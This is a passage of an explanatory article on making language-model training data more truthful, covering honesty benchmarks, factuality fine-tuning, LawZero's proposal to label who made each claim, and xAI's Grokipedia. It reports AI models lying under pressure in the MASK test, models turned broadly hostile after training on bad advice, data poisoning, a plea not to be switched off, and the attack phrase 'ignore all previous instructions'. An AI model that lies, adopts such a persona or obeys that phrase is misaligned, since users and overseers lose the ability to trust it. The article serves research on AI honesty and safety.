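Critics have also questioned whether users want more abstention. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that people would quickly abandon an assistant that declined to answer 30 percent of their questions, and that measuring uncertainty makes each answer more expensive. The check in the trial needed three model calls instead of one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. They also cite proofs that models that generalize beyond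 their training text must either produce some invalid statements or lose much of the variety of valid statements. A database that returns "I don't know" for most questions avoids hallucination by losing that variety.

### What TruthfulQA and MASK measure

To find out whether cleaner data helps, researchers need tests that separate knowledge from honesty. They usually use TruthfulQA, but it mainly tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Larger models did worse on it at first because they had learned more of them. Ren and colleagues note that the trend reversed with still larger models.

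The style of the test's answers also helps reveal which are true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited the current version, which offers one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. The researchers trained a very simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as the number of negative words, the amount of hedging and the length. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the count of negative words, its accuracy fell to 62.5 percent.

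In a test of misconceptions, negative answers are often correct, so this cue is partly natural. The audit also does not show that models' existing scores come from such cues. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions on which the six features are almost useless, and they report that the subset measures truthfulness as well as the full test.

Other tests have worse problems. In HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot hallucinations, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A developer who trained a truth filter on such data might get a filter that rates short sentences as more likely to be true.

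MASK tests honesty instead. Each of its 1,500 items concerns an established fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 percent in 2020. The model first gets a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. It also gets several neutral questions about the fact, which show what it consistently states. Another model reads the replies, and a reply to the first prompt counts as a lie if it contradicts the consistent answer to the neutral questions. Refusals and evasive replies do not count as lies.

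Of the models that Ren and colleagues tested in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 percent of items, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 percent. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 percent. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to design decisions and post-training, and larger models may also be better at carrying out an instruction to mislead. The negative correlation therefore doesn't prove that size causes dishonesty.

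A model that consistently repeated falsehoods could still get a perfect honesty score on MASK, so cleaner data need not raise it.

### Training on selected facts

Further training on reliable text can make a model more accurate, but evidently only if the text is in a form the model can learn from. In an early test, Lee, Ping and colleagues continued training language models on Wikipedia (*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, 2022). This did not reliably reduce errors, partly because a sentence such as "He was born in 1943" leaves unclear who "he" is. Putting the article's title before each sentence, and training only on the later part of the sentence, worked much better.

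Post-training on true text can even backfire. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) trained three 7-billion-parameter assistants to write biographies, summarize plots and define medical terms. They trained some versions on Wikipedia text, which they assumed was correct, and others on the model's own earlier answers, after a program had split these into separate claims and removed doubtful ones.

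The team compared two ways of finding doubtful claims: checking each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article, and using a linear probe on the model's internal activations. The table shows the share of claims in new answers from the model Mistral that Wikipedia supported.

| Further training | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
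| Wikipedia text, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Own answers, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The last method gave the best results for all three models, although its training data contained more errors than the data checked against Wikipedia. On plots, training on Wikipedia text made the other two models less accurate. Llama 2's share of supported claims fell from 47.4 to 25.8 percent.

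Suppose a developer trains an assistant to answer that Otterby's first mayor was Thomas Pell. If the assistant learned this name in pretraining, the example teaches it to use what it knows. If not, the example teaches it to give a specific name without grounds, and it may then do the same for towns whose mayors it has never heard of. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new facts first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Newman and colleagues also found that filtering by probe usually helped most on people and topics that are rare in a public corpus, as this explanation predicts.

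The study doesn't show that checking is useless. As training data, Mistral's own answers were no better than Wikipedia text for biographies, and much worse for medical terms, until the team removed doubtful claims. The probes also depended on outside evidence, because the team trained them on a few hundred topics that the Wikipedia checker had labelled. And the team trained the models on Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps as on their own answers, which may have increased the harm from unfamiliar facts.

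Much of the improvement over the original models came from making fewer claims. After training, Mistral's biographies averaged about 10 claims instead of 63, and it declined nearly 30 percent of requests to write one. The comparison between types of training data is fairer because the team kept the lengths similar.

These results apply to post-training, where a few thousand examples teach a model when to answer. In pretraining, every fact is new at first, and the model learns it from repeated statements. These results are therefore not a reason for a developer to remove unfamiliar truths from a pretraining corpus. It makes more sense to add them there and then train the assistant to answer only questions it has learned something about.

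### Wrong answers in one field

Wrong answers in post-training can change how a model behaves on subjects those answers don't cover. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The assistants then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. When asked open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, some gave harmful or hostile answers up to 40 percent of the time.

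In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in several fields. Broad misbehaviour appeared once incorrect answers made up between a quarter and three quarters of the examples, depending on the field. Further training on only a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

The team traced the effect to internal features that are also active when a model processes text by or about morally dubious characters. This fits the idea that models group writers by their habits. Training on bad advice seems to teach a model to imitate the kind of person who would give it, who is likely to be unpleasant in other ways too.

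This is a strong reason to check post-training data carefully, which is feasible because that data is comparatively small. It is a much weaker reason to check a whole pretraining corpus, because wrong statements on the web are a minority on most subjects and are mixed with text by many other kinds of writer. The poisoned medical models made more errors even on medical topics that the false articles had not covered, but nobody tested whether they had become hostile or deceptive. Bad medical advice is harmful as well as false, so these experiments can't show that an outdated population figure would have any such effect.

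### Probable statements and true ones

In the essay *Against All Likelihood* (2 December 2026), Lopez-Paz argues that the training objective itself is the problem. Pretraining makes models prefer probable text, but an improbable statement can be true, such as the statement that a particular person won this week's lottery. Probable text can also be false. If a corpus repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model that predicts this text well will reproduce that claim.

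Lopez-Paz, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, proposes invariance as a better sign of truth. On this view, a fact is objective if it stays the same when the observer, the source or the circumstances change. People believe that Paris is the capital of France because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers all agree. They would dismiss a claim that the capital is Berlin if only one source made it, however often that source repeated it.

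A statistical example from the essay shows how the true explanation can fit the training data worse than a false one. Suppose rain upstream determines the height of a river, apart from some random variation, and the height determines how many cellars flood. In symbols,

height = rain + noise with variance e²,
cellars = height + noise with variance 1,

where e differs from one region to another, and rain also has variance e². A program has to predict the height. In a region where e is 2, using rain alone gives an average squared error of 4. The best formula that uses both rain and flooded cellars has an error of only 0.8, so training will choose it. But in a calm region where e is 0.1, the formula that uses both has an error of 0.64, while rain alone has an error of 0.01. Only the rule based on rain describes the cause, and only that rule is the same everywhere.

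Lopez-Paz suggests a procedure for language models that leaves pretraining unchanged. The model first lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, such as those of three medical specialists. It answers from each perspective, then extracts what the answers have in common, or abstains if they share nothing. The developer can also train the model on the result.

The essay also suggests wording a question so that its answer is the same in every situation. For example, "What was the population of Otterby in 2010?" works better than "What is the population of Otterby?", because every accurate page gives 40,000 for 2010, while old and new pages give different figures for the current population.

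The proposal is still a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no test of it on language models. Earlier attempts to train simpler programs to find invariant patterns had little success, and there is no general rule for choosing the changes under which a true claim must hold. Lopez-Paz also concedes that a single model's perspectives are not independent sources. If the same mistake appears throughout the corpus, every specialist the model imagines may repeat it.

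Lopez-Paz argues that ordinary training cannot show a model every pattern in every setting, however large the corpus, because the world keeps producing new settings.

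## LawZero's proposal to label claims instead of deleting them

A developer could leave false claims in a corpus and record who made them. The most detailed plan of this kind comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true.

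LawZero's main aim is safety. Ordinary models learn first to imitate people and then to win their approval, and Bengio and colleagues worry that both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. They argue that a Predictor is very unlikely to develop such goals if it learns only to explain a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. Their argument depends partly on a new way of preparing training data, which they call contextualization.

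### Facts and communication acts

Contextualization sorts everything in the corpus into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something, along with where and when. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called this process a "truthification pipeline" because every record it produces is supposed to be true. For example, a website's false claim that the Earth is flat becomes a true record that the website made that claim.

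Suppose Mary Dunn, the river warden in Otterby, posts this on the river authority's website on 3 March 2026: "Good morning, everyone. The gauge under the bridge read 2.31 metres at 8 a.m. The new bypass has made flooding worse." The software also has the gauge's log, which shows the same reading.

| Original sentence | Record after contextualization | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Good morning, everyone. | Mary Dunn wrote "Good morning, everyone" on the river authority's website on 3 March 2026. | Communication act |
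| The gauge under the bridge read 2.31 metres at 8 a.m. | The gauge under Otterby bridge read 2.31 metres at 8 a.m. on 3 March 2026. | Fact |
| The new bypass has made flooding worse. | Mary Dunn stated on the river authority's website on 3 March 2026 that the new bypass has made flooding worse. | Communication act |

Without the log, the reading would be just another statement by Dunn. The greeting is neither true nor false, but the record of it is true, so the model can learn from that record.

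### Inferring whether a claim is true

The corpus does not establish whether the bypass has made flooding worse, so the model has to treat this as a hidden variable and estimate its probability. A component called the Explainer generates possible reasons why Dunn wrote the sentence. She may have opposed the bypass from the start, or be repeating what a neighbour told her. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to always include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor then has to give that possibility a probability, and training favours the probabilities that best explain the whole collection of records.

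Ravfogel and colleagues found that ordinary models can develop an internal signal for truth without such labels. In LawZero's proposal, by contrast, the hidden variable is a sentence in plain language, so a user can ask about it directly. The user can ask "Would Mary Dunn say that the bypass has made flooding worse?" and "Has the bypass made flooding worse?" and get a separate answer to each.

A small example shows how claims can count as evidence. The county's engineers report that the bridge's east pier is cracked, while a travel blog says that it is sound. The corpus also contains 20 earlier claims from each source that measurements have since settled. The engineers were right about 18 of them and the blog about 12, which suggests that the engineers are right 90 percent of the time and the blog 60 percent. If a crack seemed as likely as not to begin with, and the two sources make their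 mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a crack = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6.

The engineers would report a crack 90 percent of the time if there was one and 10 percent if there wasn't. The blog would call the pier sound 40 percent of the time if it was cracked and 60 percent if it wasn't. Odds of 6 to 1 that the pier is cracked mean a probability of 86 percent.

If ten such blogs independently said the pier was sound, the probability of a crack would fall to 13.5 percent. But if nine of them had copied the tenth, all ten would count as one source and the probability would stay at 86 percent. The model therefore has to work out which sources copied others, a problem that Knowledge-Based Trust also had difficulty with. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that the Predictor need not conclude that the Earth is flat even if many people say it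 is. A better explanation for their claims would be that they belong to a group with a shared false belief.

Dates would help with outdated claims. If every page about Otterby carries its date, the single hypothesis that the town has grown explains both population figures without any of the pages being wrong.

No computer could exactly calculate the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the entire dataset. The Predictor is a neural network, and training would push it towards those probabilities without explicit calculation.

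### The case for labelling

Unlike deletion, contextualization keeps the whole page, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it removes no information. In principle, the Predictor could also do the job of an ordinary language model. For a page that begins "Otterby has", it could assign a probability to the statement that the next token is "40,000", and to a similar statement for every other possible token. Together, these probabilities would predict the next token. The paper does not test this. It also assumes that the software keeps the original wording and context, which programs that split text into claims often fail to do.

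Labelling also lets a developer train on disputed claims without first ruling on them. People disagree about whether moral statements can be true at all, but everyone can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong". The Predictor may later have to give a probability for such a claim, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise convergence on moral truth.

Finally, the model would not need to imitate the people in its training data. An ordinary model trained on a plea not to be switched off learns to continue such pleas. The Predictor would learn that somebody wrote the plea and would try to infer why. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the same point about the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which attackers use to hijack chatbots. The Predictor would treat the phrase only as a record that someone had written those words.

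Contextualization might also weaken data poisoning. A planted medical article would be evidence only that some web page had made a claim, and the claim's truth would be just one possible explanation for the page. Bengio and colleagues call this a partial defence, because an attacker could still distort the corpus as a whole or fool the contextualization software. When an audience member raised poisoning after the talk, Bengio added that developers would need to verify that text comes from the page it is attributed to. That would stop forgery, but an attacker could still publish lies on a real website they run, and the label would be accurate.

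### Subjects with few observed facts

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections. The most serious for a web corpus is that directly observed facts are rare outside mathematics and science. Nearly every record about history, politics or what people want would be a communication act. The model might learn to use the factual form for gauge readings and theorems but learn little about what that form means for a claim about a war.

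They reply that the model gets practice in every subject, because explaining why someone made a claim requires assessing whether it is true. They also expect the model to favor true explanations. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of authors wrote about it in several languages. Without that fact, the model would need a separate explanation for each author. Since the same words name both the claim and the hidden fact, they expect what the model learns about language to carry over to subjects where it has seen no confirmed facts.

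The pier example shows why observed facts matter. If no measurement had settled any of the sources' earlier claims, at least two explanations would fit the reports equally well. The pier may be cracked, with the engineers right 90 percent of the time and the blog 60 percent. Or it may be sound, with the engineers right 10 percent of the time and the blog 40 percent. Both explanations give the two reports a probability of 36 percent, so the model cannot choose between them from the reports alone. It needs some confirmed facts, or a starting assumption that most sources are usually right.

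Real text offers more clues than this. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hidden variable with the wrong meaning would also have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. Scattered errors would fail that test, but a coherent falsehood might pass most of it, because a propaganda network can publish thousands of pages that agree with each other in several languages. Source labels would give the Predictor a clue that the models in Krestnikov's experiments with false rules lacked, since it could use them to detect that all the pages came from one group. But the labels would not show which of two groups is right. Where measurements are missing, "true" could come to mean something like "what reputable sources say", and nobody would notice until those sources were wrong.

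When asked after the talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning. He had arguments that it would not happen but could not rule it out completely. He suggested testing for it by comparing how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use words.

The paper assumes that factual explanations tend to win and that the model understands what factual statements mean, and it describes both as premises that researchers still have to test. Its results on accuracy apply in the limit of unlimited computing power, and some also need unlimited data. Its main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor and does not address how often the Predictor would be right about Otterby. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports the probability that its data and starting assumptions support, so even an ideal Predictor can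 be wrong if its data are misleading.

### Who decides what enters as fact

Contextualization would require far less checking than fact-checking the whole web, but someone would still have to decide which records get the factual form. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for that decision but do not provide a finished algorithm.

Their own examples show how hard it is to separate facts from communication acts. The paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Both are true, but scientists established them by weighing a great deal of evidence, not by reading an instrument or writing a mathematical proof. Elsewhere the paper classes published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the model need not accept the current consensus, and Bengio said the same of claims in scientific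 papers. The Otterby census could get either label, because it is a measurement of the town but most people know it only because the council published it.

The plan for an early version is looser. Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, suggested having language models label who said what and draw up a list of trusted facts, with a little human oversight. The list could start with statements that 99.9 percent of people would accept. Bengio answered that this was "exactly the plan". Nearly everything on such a list would be true, but selecting statements by agreement could let in errors that almost everybody repeats.

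A mistake in the factual form could do more harm than the same mistake on an ordinary page, because the model takes it as certain. If the software wrongly recorded as a fact that the east pier is sound, no number of engineers' reports could change the model's answer. The model would also count the engineers' correct report as a mistake, so their record would fall from 18 out of 20 to 18 out of 21, while the blog's would rise from 12 out of 20 to 13 out of 21. One such error would matter little, but a thousand in the same direction would teach the model to distrust the sources that were right. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend data-quality checks and a Predictor that declines to answer when it is unsure.

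Reading the same 15-trillion-token corpus and writing out a labelled version of similar length would cost roughly $26 million at the same model prices as before. Searching the web once for each of its 300 billion claims would cost at least $3 billion. If one claim in a thousand received the factual form, there would be 300 million facts, and software that was right about 99 percent of them would enter 3 million falsehoods as certain. Checking all 300 million by hand, at six minutes each, would take about 15,000 people a year. That effort would be enormous but not impossible, and a developer could start with far fewer facts.

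The remaining records also need checking for who said what, though not for whether it is true. If software attributed the grandmother's story, the denial and the reader's comment in the Otterby blog post to one author, that author would seem to contradict themselves. Web pages often don't name an author, and the audits of dataset records suggest that developers lose much of the information they do have.

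A developer or government that wanted to influence the Predictor would therefore focus on the short list of facts. It could have its own statistics entered as measurements while its critics' statements stayed in the corpus as claims, so it would not need to censor them.

### Experiments with source labels

Scientist AI needs a model that can learn from cases with known answers which sources to trust, and then use that to judge other claims. Two experiments from 2023 suggest that language models can do this to some extent. Both used fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset.

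Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings. They trained a model on "definitions" linking each string to a person, and on questions and answers about the strings. Each definition carried one of two meaningless tags, and only definitions with one of the tags agreed with the answers. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, again using both tags but without any questions and answers. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had evidently learned to absorb more from text with that tag, which is what a source label is meant to achieve.

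The second experiment in *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) used something closer to news. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two outlets' contradictory descriptions of invented chatbots, along with examples of how some of the chatbots behaved. One outlet's descriptions matched the examples more often. When the researchers asked the model to act as chatbots it knew only from descriptions, it tended to follow the more reliable outlet. This tendency weakened as the outlets became closer in reliability.

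In both experiments the researchers supplied the correct answers, and the model had only two kinds of source to compare. The web has millions of sources, and most of them make few claims that anyone has confirmed or refuted.

Evidence from pretraining covers far more text but measures something else. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web address before its text for the first 90 percent of training, then left the addresses out. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the benchmark scores of one trained without the addresses, with 33 percent less data. Putting Wikipedia's address in a prompt made the model's output less harmful, and an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved its answers to common-knowledge questions.

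These results show that labels are easy to add and help a model, but not that the model learned which sites are accurate. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes during training worked about as well, so much of the benefit seems to come from knowing which pages come from the same site. The invented address worked even though the model had not learned that any such site was accurate, presumably because the name suggests a page of correct answers. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the model gave less weight to false claims from unreliable sites, and their labels did not distinguish between what is claimed on a site and what is true.

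The planted-fact experiments by Slocum and colleagues are a reason for caution, because the credibility of the apparent sources mattered less than agreement between the documents.

Finished models also make poor use of source information in their prompts. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave assistants documents of differing trustworthiness and measured whether they ignored the untrustworthy ones. No model did so consistently, and even the best commercial model failed up to 70 percent of the time. Models that reasoned before answering tended to do better, but larger models did not always beat smaller ones. Newer models may have improved, and none of those tested had been trained on contextualized text.

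### From requirements to a working model

LawZero appears not to have published a contextualized corpus or a Predictor trained on one. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

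Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch. It also hopes to continue training existing models on contextualized data, which would be much cheaper. The mathematical guarantees would not apply to those models, because they have already learned from text that does not separate claims from facts. LawZero would have to test whether their honesty had improved.

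Bengio and colleagues propose asking the model about the same claim in both forms, checking that its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and testing the factual form on subjects where the model has seen mostly communication acts. In a strict version of the last test, researchers would choose a science with plenty of measurements, such as chemistry, and remove every measurement from the factual records, leaving only what people had written about the subject. They could then compare the Predictor's probabilities with the withheld measurements. If the Predictor did no better than a count of how many sources made each claim, there would be little reason to trust its probabilities for claims about a war.

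## xAI's plan to rewrite its training data

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has proposed having a model correct the text in the training corpus, whereas LawZero would leave a false claim in and record who made it. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Musk announced the plan on X on 20 June 2025 and complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. xAI's model, Grok, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true.

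### What xAI has done since

The announcement did not explain how Grok would recognise an error, what it would do when good sources disagree, or whether xAI would keep the original text. xAI has since released Grok 4, but no public document appears to show whether the company rewrote its corpus or trained any model on the result. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes Grok's training data as undisclosed.

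Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, is the closest thing to the plan that outsiders can examine. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

Grokipedia is evidence of how Grok rewrites reference text, but nothing shows that it is Grok's training corpus. It is far too small to be the whole corpus. The site now has about 6 million articles. Even if they averaged 7,700 words, the length of its articles on heavily edited subjects, they would contain about 60 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

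### Grokipedia's sources

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded almost the whole site within days of its launch. Fifty-six percent of the articles carried a notice that their text came from Wikipedia. Some were copied so closely that they kept Wikipedia's mistakes, such as "Commissioned on 1996" in an entry on an Indian power station.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also counted citations to websites that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted. This measure favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the foundation behind Wikipedia. But a comparison using independent ratings gave a similar result. Sites with very low ratings received only 0.03 percent of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia.

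Two later studies compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on the subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most often. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) found that 34 percent of 17,790 Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's and 66 percent differed substantially. Mehdizadeh and colleagues used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source.

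| Measure | Date | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | October 2025 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| References per 1,000 words | November 2025 | 35 | 20 |
| Citations to news reports | September 2026 | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Citations to academic work | September 2026 | about 27% | about 10% |

User-generated content, such as forum posts and personal blogs, made up a share of citations 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also found 269 citations to Grokipedia itself in 29 of the 1,000 articles, which means a mistake in one article can now serve as evidence for another. They had found no such citations in a smaller sample from November 2025.

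### Its accuracy

These studies classify sources and do not test whether the articles are true. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) came closer to such a test in *LLMpedia*. They took 1,000 heavily edited subjects, had a language model extract up to ten claims from each Grokipedia article, and checked the claims against Wikipedia and a list of 133 vetted websites. They ran the same check on articles that a language model had written purely from memory, and these proved more factual than Grokipedia's. But Saeed and Razniewski produced the competing articles themselves, and their method gives no credit for a true detail that neither Wikipedia nor the vetted sites mention.

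Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, could check such details in one Grokipedia article because it was about him. The 5,600-word article was labeled as fact-checked by Grok, but he found 32 errors in it, only seven of which he classed as inventions. Another article merged his life with that of a baseball manager of the same name. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors, though he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked criticism of his work. He credits Grokipedia with adding context that Wikipedia often lacks.

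PolitiFact found a similar problem in the entry on the singer Feist. Grok had copied Wikipedia's text and added that Feist's father died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017, when he was still alive. These cases are too few to give an error rate for 6 million articles, and nobody appears to have measured one on a random sample. But the cases do suggest that "adding missing information" is the riskier half of Musk's plan, because every addition could introduce a mistake.

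### Political criticism of Grok and its rivals

Musk considers Wikipedia too liberal, and critics accuse Grok of spreading Musk's politics. Supporting either charge requires evidence of false statements or a consistent lean across comparable subjects, and some sign that the owner or editors caused the problem.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the political lean of Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a program estimated how likely the author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. About nine in ten Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of Democrats did.

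The difference depended on the politicians' own views. Among the 1,022 with voting records in Congress, the more conservative a politician's record was, the more conservative the text sounded, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Its biographies of the most liberal politicians therefore moved to the left. Koch and Posztos also compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money with 31 in similar races where it had not. The first group's biographies had shifted slightly further to the right, but chance could explain the difference.

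The program cannot distinguish text that takes a politician's side from text that only describes their positions. Where Wikipedia reports that the governor of Ohio signed an abortion law, Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". This description may well be true, so a fact-checker would approve it.

Koch and Posztos did not test whether other language models would write the biographies in the same way, so their results cannot show that Grok is more slanted than its rivals. Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), another audit, cites a study that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia.

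Musk's "divisive facts" should be treated the same way. Each one is either true or false, regardless of who dislikes it. But a developer who collects only the truths that embarrass one side will get a slanted corpus, even if every statement in it is true.

### Rewriting in ordinary pretraining

Many developers already have models rewrite web pages, mainly because good text is scarce. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common instructions, one to turn a page into clear prose like Wikipedia's and the other to turn it into questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared instructions, models and source texts, and used the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes projects that restructure code and mathematics, with large gains on reasoning tests.

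Rewriting can also improve scores on tests of truthfulness. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding rewritten pages to the best tenth of the raw text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 23.4 to 26.6 percent. The added pages made the training text more varied, so the gain is weak evidence that the rewriting removed errors.

Developers usually want a rewrite to keep the original's meaning. *RePro* (2025) trains the rewriting model with rewards for better writing and for preserving meaning, structure and length. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested a similar method on 1,000 new documents. The researchers measured how many of the names in the original reappeared in the rewrite. They also used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context and gives about 1 for identical texts.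 The trained model's rewrites averaged 0.75, compared with 0.68 before this training.

Checks like these would not work for xAI's plan, because its purpose is to change what the text claims. Suppose a page gives Otterby's old population of 40,000. The similarity score will be almost the same whether Grok changes the figure to the correct 52,000 or a mistaken 25,000. Counting the surviving names would not catch an invented award that Grok added to a biography, because nothing from the original would be missing.

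Checking a correction requires evidence from outside the page. Because searching for that evidence would cost far more than the rewriting, a developer will be tempted to let the model correct pages from memory, which contains many of the same errors as the corpus.

### Who should decide what is true

People who favour correction can point out that every corpus is already the result of selection. FineWeb-Edu leaves out more than nine tenths of its source text for lack of teaching value, so it would be odd to object to a developer correcting a date. Leaving a known error in place is also a choice, and users bear the consequences. Developers sell their models and are responsible for them, just as a publisher is responsible for a wrong dose in a medical handbook even if many websites give the same one.

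One objection is that a single company would have too much reach. A newspaper that gets something wrong has competitors, and readers know which paper they are reading. A correction in a corpus can affect every answer a model gives on the subject, and can spread to other AI systems. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) quotes a count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, most often by ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

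Rewriting can also remove one side of a dispute without anyone noticing. Otterby's council says that the town's bypass has cut traffic, and the shopkeepers don't believe it. If a model rewrites the shopkeepers' posts to match the council's claim, a successor trained on them will learn that everyone agrees the bypass cut traffic.

False statements are part of the historical record too. In April 1912, some newspapers reported that everyone aboard the *Titanic* was safe. A historian needs those reports as they were printed, and a model trained only on corrected versions could not explain why families first celebrated. Rewriting a page also attributes to its author words they never wrote, which deleting it does not.

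Finally, some minority views turn out to be right. Most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s. A model that corrected geology texts to match the consensus of 1940 would have removed the theory along with the evidence for it.

These objections are strongest for politics, recent history and unsettled science, where a correction is most likely to reflect the corrector's own views. They have little force against fixing a misprint or a wrong sum, so a developer could reasonably correct such errors and leave disputed claims unchanged.

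### Mill's argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gives several reasons not to silence an opinion. It may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes they cannot be wrong. It may be mostly false and still contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the true view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. They lose the "clearer perception and livelier impression of truth, produced by its collision with error".

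Mill's warning about infallibility applies fully to a training corpus. A company that lets Grok delete errors from trillions of words is relying on Grok to judge what is an error, and Grokipedia gives good reason to doubt that it can do so reliably.

Mill's argument about collision applies less well to pretraining. He has in mind people who hear an objection, look for a reply and come to understand their own view better. In pretraining, another page with Otterby's old population only makes the model more likely to give the wrong number. When Krestnikov trained models on a true rule and one consistent false rule equally often, the models did not assign a higher probability to the true one.

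A weaker version of the argument has some support. The full version of Ravfogel and colleagues' small model learned to recognise falsehoods only when its training data contained some, which is a reason to keep some falsehoods but not all of them. The closest thing to Mill's collision of truth with error is a page that states a myth and then refutes it. A rewriting model instructed to delete errors might remove the myth and leave the refutation without the claim it refutes.

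Mill was also writing about people whom the law or public opinion silences. A developer who leaves a web page out of the training data doesn't silence the person who wrote it, because the page stays online. This difference matters less if most people come to learn about a subject from a few models.

Mill also distinguishes between trusting a view because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it is true in order to prevent such attempts. A correction could earn the first kind of trust only if outsiders can see and challenge it.

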